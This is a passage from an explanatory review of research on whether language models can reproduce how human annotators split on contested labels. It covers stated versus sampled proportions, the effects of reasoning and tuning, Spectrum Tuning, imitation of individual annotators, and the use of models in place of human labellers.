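| 50 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies of each question, with answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| The share of people who chose each answer | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.178 on the Pew questions, so training on the most common answer achieved little. The last row uses soft labels, which adjust the probabilities of the answer options directly instead of teaching the model to write percentages. This method and copying questions score nearly the same, as they should if soft and individual labels have the same minimum. Suh and colleagues prefer soft labels and say that the advantage exceeds the rounding error from copying, but the gaps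 are smaller than the rounding errors they calculate.

### Stating a split and sampling from it

A model contains information about how people would split if some method can recover the split from it. Stating the split when asked and reproducing it across repeated answers are two separate abilities. The last section described how preference tuning can turn a 60–40 split into a 98–2 one. A model tuned this way would call the tweet offensive nearly every time, but might still write "about 60%" if asked what share of people would agree.

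Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared stated with sampled proportions as part of a larger experiment. They used five datasets, one each on hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, positive emotions, negative emotions and ambiguous emotions. They tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, under three reasoning conditions, with or without examples in the prompt, and with stated or sampled proportions, for a total of 60 set-ups.

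They scored predictions mainly by the average gap between the predicted and actual share (p) of annotators who gave a positive label, and by the correlation between the predicted and actual variance, p(1 − p). The correlation shows whether a model can distinguish contested items from uncontested ones. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, if a model predicts that 40% of annotators will find a tweet offensive and 60% do, it gets the variance exactly right but the majority opinion wrong.

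Stated proportions had the smaller gap in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons on ordinary items, and in 98.3% on items with high disagreement. They also tracked variance better in 95% of comparisons, but identified the majority label better in only 28%, so the best method for getting the majority label from a model isn't the best for estimating how annotators are divided.

The test put sampling at somewhat of a disadvantage. Ni and colleagues asked the sampled models for the most likely human label, and a model that follows this instruction perfectly will give the majority's answer every time. They also drew only ten samples, which give as rough an estimate of a share as a panel of ten people would. Still, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) also found that tuned models' stated distributions were consistently more accurate than the probabilities the models gave each option, which involve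 no sampling error.

### Reasoning models and contested items

The three reasoning conditions in Ni and colleagues' experiment were conventionally tuned models answering directly, the same models told to reason step by step, and models from DeepSeek's R1 series. R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the smaller models in the series learned by imitating its output. The experiment paired each R1-series model with a conventional model built on the same base.

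The high-disagreement test used up to 200 items per dataset on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators. The R1 models beat their counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons on these items. On ordinary items they did slightly better than their counterparts on the average gap, winning 62% of comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning improved the conventional models' results in 72% of comparisons on ordinary items and 70% on high-disagreement ones. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

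The average gaps on contested items are closer than the 18% suggests. These are for stated proportions, with no examples in the prompt, averaged over the five model sizes:

| Dataset | Conventional, direct answer | Conventional, step by step | R1 series | ModernBERT, trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
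| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

On four of the five datasets, the R1 models did better than conventional models that answered directly, though most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included examples. More worryingly, every language-model average error in the table is larger than 0.167. Guessing 50% every time would never be off by more than that, because the minority's share on these items is always between a third and a half.

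The same reasoning casts doubt on the best result. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels, had a gap of only 0.094 on contested chatbot preferences. But on ordinary pairs from that dataset, its predicted variance barely correlated with the actual variance (0.003), probably because it gave almost every pair a middling figure. The best large language model's correlation was also weak, at 0.23. On hate speech, where the text is a better guide to whether people will disagree, the correlation was 0.46 for the best large model and 0.55 for a second small model trained on human labels.

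Larger models were generally better, but size helped more with the majority label than with contested items. Examples in the prompt reduced the gap in 80% of comparisons on hate speech and in none on chatbot preferences.

To see why R1 did poorly, the researchers read 40 cases where it disagreed with its conventional counterpart. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model's responses took people's different backgrounds into account. R1's approach matches what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, which is reasonable for deciding what the label should be but doesn't reliably predict which labels annotators will choose.

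Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven open reasoning models before and after reasoning, using sentence pairs and short stories that 100 people had judged. Reasoning brought the models' answer probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 cases. This comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because the "before" condition forces the models to answer in a way they were not trained to. The two studies are still compatible if reasoning itself helps but training on problems with one right answer hurts, which is also how Ni and colleagues interpret their results.

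Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by other models. On one set of sentence pairs, the source of the reasoning explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The model reading the reasoning explained 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning text therefore largely determines which answer a model ranks first, while the probabilities of the other answers depend mostly on the model reading it.

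### Tests of newer models

Ni and colleagues' models date from around the start of 2025. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two open models with 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 times to name the emotion in each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments and compared the spread of its answers with the annotators' labels.

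| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence from human labels | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.47 |

The newer models did no better than the older open ones, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels, did far better. RoBERTa may have had an unfair advantage, because the test comments came from the whole dataset and it could have trained on some of them. The test also relied on sampling, and the two commercial models are small versions, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 can state how annotators split.

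Even on comments where all annotators chose the same emotion, the language models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa, so failure to represent disagreement explains only part of the gap. Three of the four language models chose disapproval and annoyance too often and "neutral" too rarely. Adjusting each emotion's frequency to match human labels cut the divergence by up to 14%, but this requires having human labels.

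### Tuned models give a narrower range of answers

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model isolates the effect of tuning more fairly. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) did this for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It measured the probability each model gave to each answer option on seven datasets, most of which record how people's answers were distributed. The tuned model's probabilities were further from the target distribution than the base model's in 20 of 21 comparisons. For example, tuning raised Gemma's divergence from 0.094 to 0.270 on questions from international opinion surveys.

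Tuned models were also worse at adapting to a particular person or source from examples in the prompt. Their accuracy was significantly lower than the base model's in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the tuned models' accuracy was higher in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in 2. The loss therefore occurred mostly on tasks where the examples have to override the answer the model would otherwise have given.

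Developers had put these models through several stages of tuning, so the study cannot show which one narrowed their answers. It also measured option probabilities, the method that does least justice to tuned models. *SimBench* let tuned models state their distributions instead, while reading option probabilities from base models. Across 20 datasets of opinions, decisions and judgements, it scored 45 models on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with human answers and 0 means no better than treating every option as equally likely. For a distribution P of human answers, a prediction Q and a uniform guess U, the basic score is

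S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)]

where TVD, total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions the same.

On this test, tuning helped larger models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, or 39.5 when allowed to reason first. Tuned models therefore retain a good deal of information about how people answer, even when their own answers hardly vary.

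But the average combines gains and losses. Hu and colleagues found that tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. They attribute this to two effects of tuning: models become better at following the instruction to predict a group's answers, but they also concentrate their predictions on fewer options. This concentration does little harm when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but it makes predictions worse when people split evenly, because the correct prediction is then uniform.

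### Restoring the range

Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning as a remedy. It trains a model on many answers from the same source, such as one person's survey responses or a collection of poems in one form. Each training sequence starts with a description of the source, followed by the answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. When it has only the description, it predicts best by spreading probability over everything the source might produce. As answers accumulate, it should narrow its predictions towards that source. The method extends the principle of training on randomly drawn individual labels to more than 90 tasks.

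The table averages the results over the three model families. The last two columns show how many different valid answers appeared among 100 answers to prompts that have many valid ones.

| Model | Divergence from target distribution | Different valid answers, instructions only | Different valid answers, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Tuned by its developer | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
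| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the base model | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from the tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

Base models can produce a wide range of answers, but few are valid unless the models are given examples. Tuned models give valid but repetitive answers. The last row shows that further training can almost completely reverse this loss of variety.

On standard tests of ability, Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as base models and generally worse than the developers' tuned versions. They also often ignored requests for an answer of a certain length. The results therefore do not show that a chatbot can represent human disagreement and still perform as well as the developers' versions on other tasks. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that these two goals may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models for them.

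Training on survey data gives a similar result. Before this training, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 from Pew respondents, much worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on one option. After training, its distance was 0.109, compared with 0.106 for the base model given the same training. The difference was larger on the General Social Survey, where the chat model's distance was 0.148 and the base model's was 0.121. Suh and colleagues also checked whether their model was responding to the group named in the prompt or just becoming more like people in general. Its predictions showed a sensible relationship to the group only after training, and this held even for groups that were not in the training data, such as 18- to 29-year-olds.

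### Imitating one annotator

Predicting how a group will split is easier than predicting what one of its members will say. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict 2,614 annotators' individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The prompt contained the text, either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

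For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographic traits improved predictions somewhat, and annotator identification numbers improved them much more. Adding the traits to the numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither helped. A new annotator's number could hardly have helped, since it was not in the training data. The failure of demographics is more revealing, because the same traits had improved predictions for the annotators in the training data.

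To explain this, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with those whose combination was common. The traits substantially improved predictions only for annotators with unique combinations. If the dataset contains just one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. Developers who test such a model only on annotators it saw in training could easily mistake this for knowledge of social groups. All the annotators were American. Traits closer to the task, such as attitudes to free speech, might have improved predictions more.

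The identification numbers helped most on texts that divided annotators. In four of the five tasks, a model given them predicted the spread of ratings almost as well for contested texts as for uncontested ones. Individual labels with identifiers therefore help, but only for people whose labels the developer already has.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tried to imitate annotators' explanations as well as their labels. They used two datasets with four annotators each, including the sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected. They first tested whether the annotators had recognizable habits. A simple classifier identified the writer of a single labelled explanation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by the same person. This supports the view that annotators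 differ in stable ways, but some of those differences are in writing style. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words like "might".

The researchers then compared three ways to imitate an annotator:

- **Prompting** gives the model 50 of the annotator's past answers, a written profile of the annotator, or both.
- **Fine-tuning** trains a small add-on to the model for each annotator.
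- **Cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO)** continues the fine-tuning with DPO, treating the target annotator's answer as preferred and a colleague's answer to the same item as rejected.

For the sentence pairs, CAPO uses only other annotators who chose the same label as the person being imitated, so it teaches the model how that person explains a label but not when they would choose a different one. The results for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. The last column shows how often a judge model picked the intended annotator when given one imitation and all four annotators' real answers.

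| Method | Correct label | Judge picks the intended annotator |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the annotator | 47.2% | 23.7% |
| Profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% |
| CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% |

Fine-tuning brought nearly all the improvement in labels. CAPO made the imitations slightly more recognizable, but a single imitation still resembled its target only a little more than chance would predict. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, particularly on labels. CAPO uses the term "rejected" unusually, since the rejected answers are valid ones from careful people. Chen and colleagues warn that preference training can exaggerate someone's habits until the imitation is easier to recognize than the person.

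### Replacing annotators with language models

A developer might replace a panel of five people by asking a language model to label a tweet five times. If people split 60–40 on the tweet and the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, its five answers will be unanimous 90% of the time, compared with 9% for five people drawn at random. A dataset built this way would have several labels per item and high agreement, and a model trained on it would learn that the tweet is uncontroversial.

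Using different models captures disagreement better than running one model repeatedly, but it is not equivalent to asking different people. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that prompting a model to imitate individual experts, using their writing and dissertations, produced little variation. Models from different companies varied much more than models from the same company. When GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances, the more they disagreed, the less often their majority label matched the experts' label. Disagreement between models can therefore help a developer decide which items need human attention. However, it cannot show how people would split, and models trained in similar ways may agree on an item that divides people.

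*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of individual annotators. The probability that a model agreed with members of a given demographic group was always between 0.46 and 0.55, and the groups it agreed with more often varied by dataset. Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models replace human annotators.

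That conclusion is too reassuring. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women dissent from the majority label on every item. A model that always gives the majority label will agree with 60% of each group and with none of the dissenters, yet a test that compares the two groups will find no bias. This may be close to the normal case, since annotators' beliefs usually predict their labels better than demographics do. The study also grouped all non-white annotators together, which could hide differences between them.

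A natural compromise is to have models label the easy items and people the contested ones, which requires identifying the contested items first. Models are more reliable on the easy items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge model giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 where all five human annotators agreed and 0.755 where no answer had a majority. Simple features of the text offer little help in finding the contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six, including hedging language. Only length was significantly associated with human disagreement, and none was associated with disagreement between models.

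A developer who needs to know how people's labels split should therefore prompt the model for that split and check its answer by having several people label each item in a random sample. Having people label only the items on which models disagree would miss items on which the models agree but people would not. The developer can also use the human labels to train a small model, like those that beat much larger models on several of Ni and colleagues' datasets.
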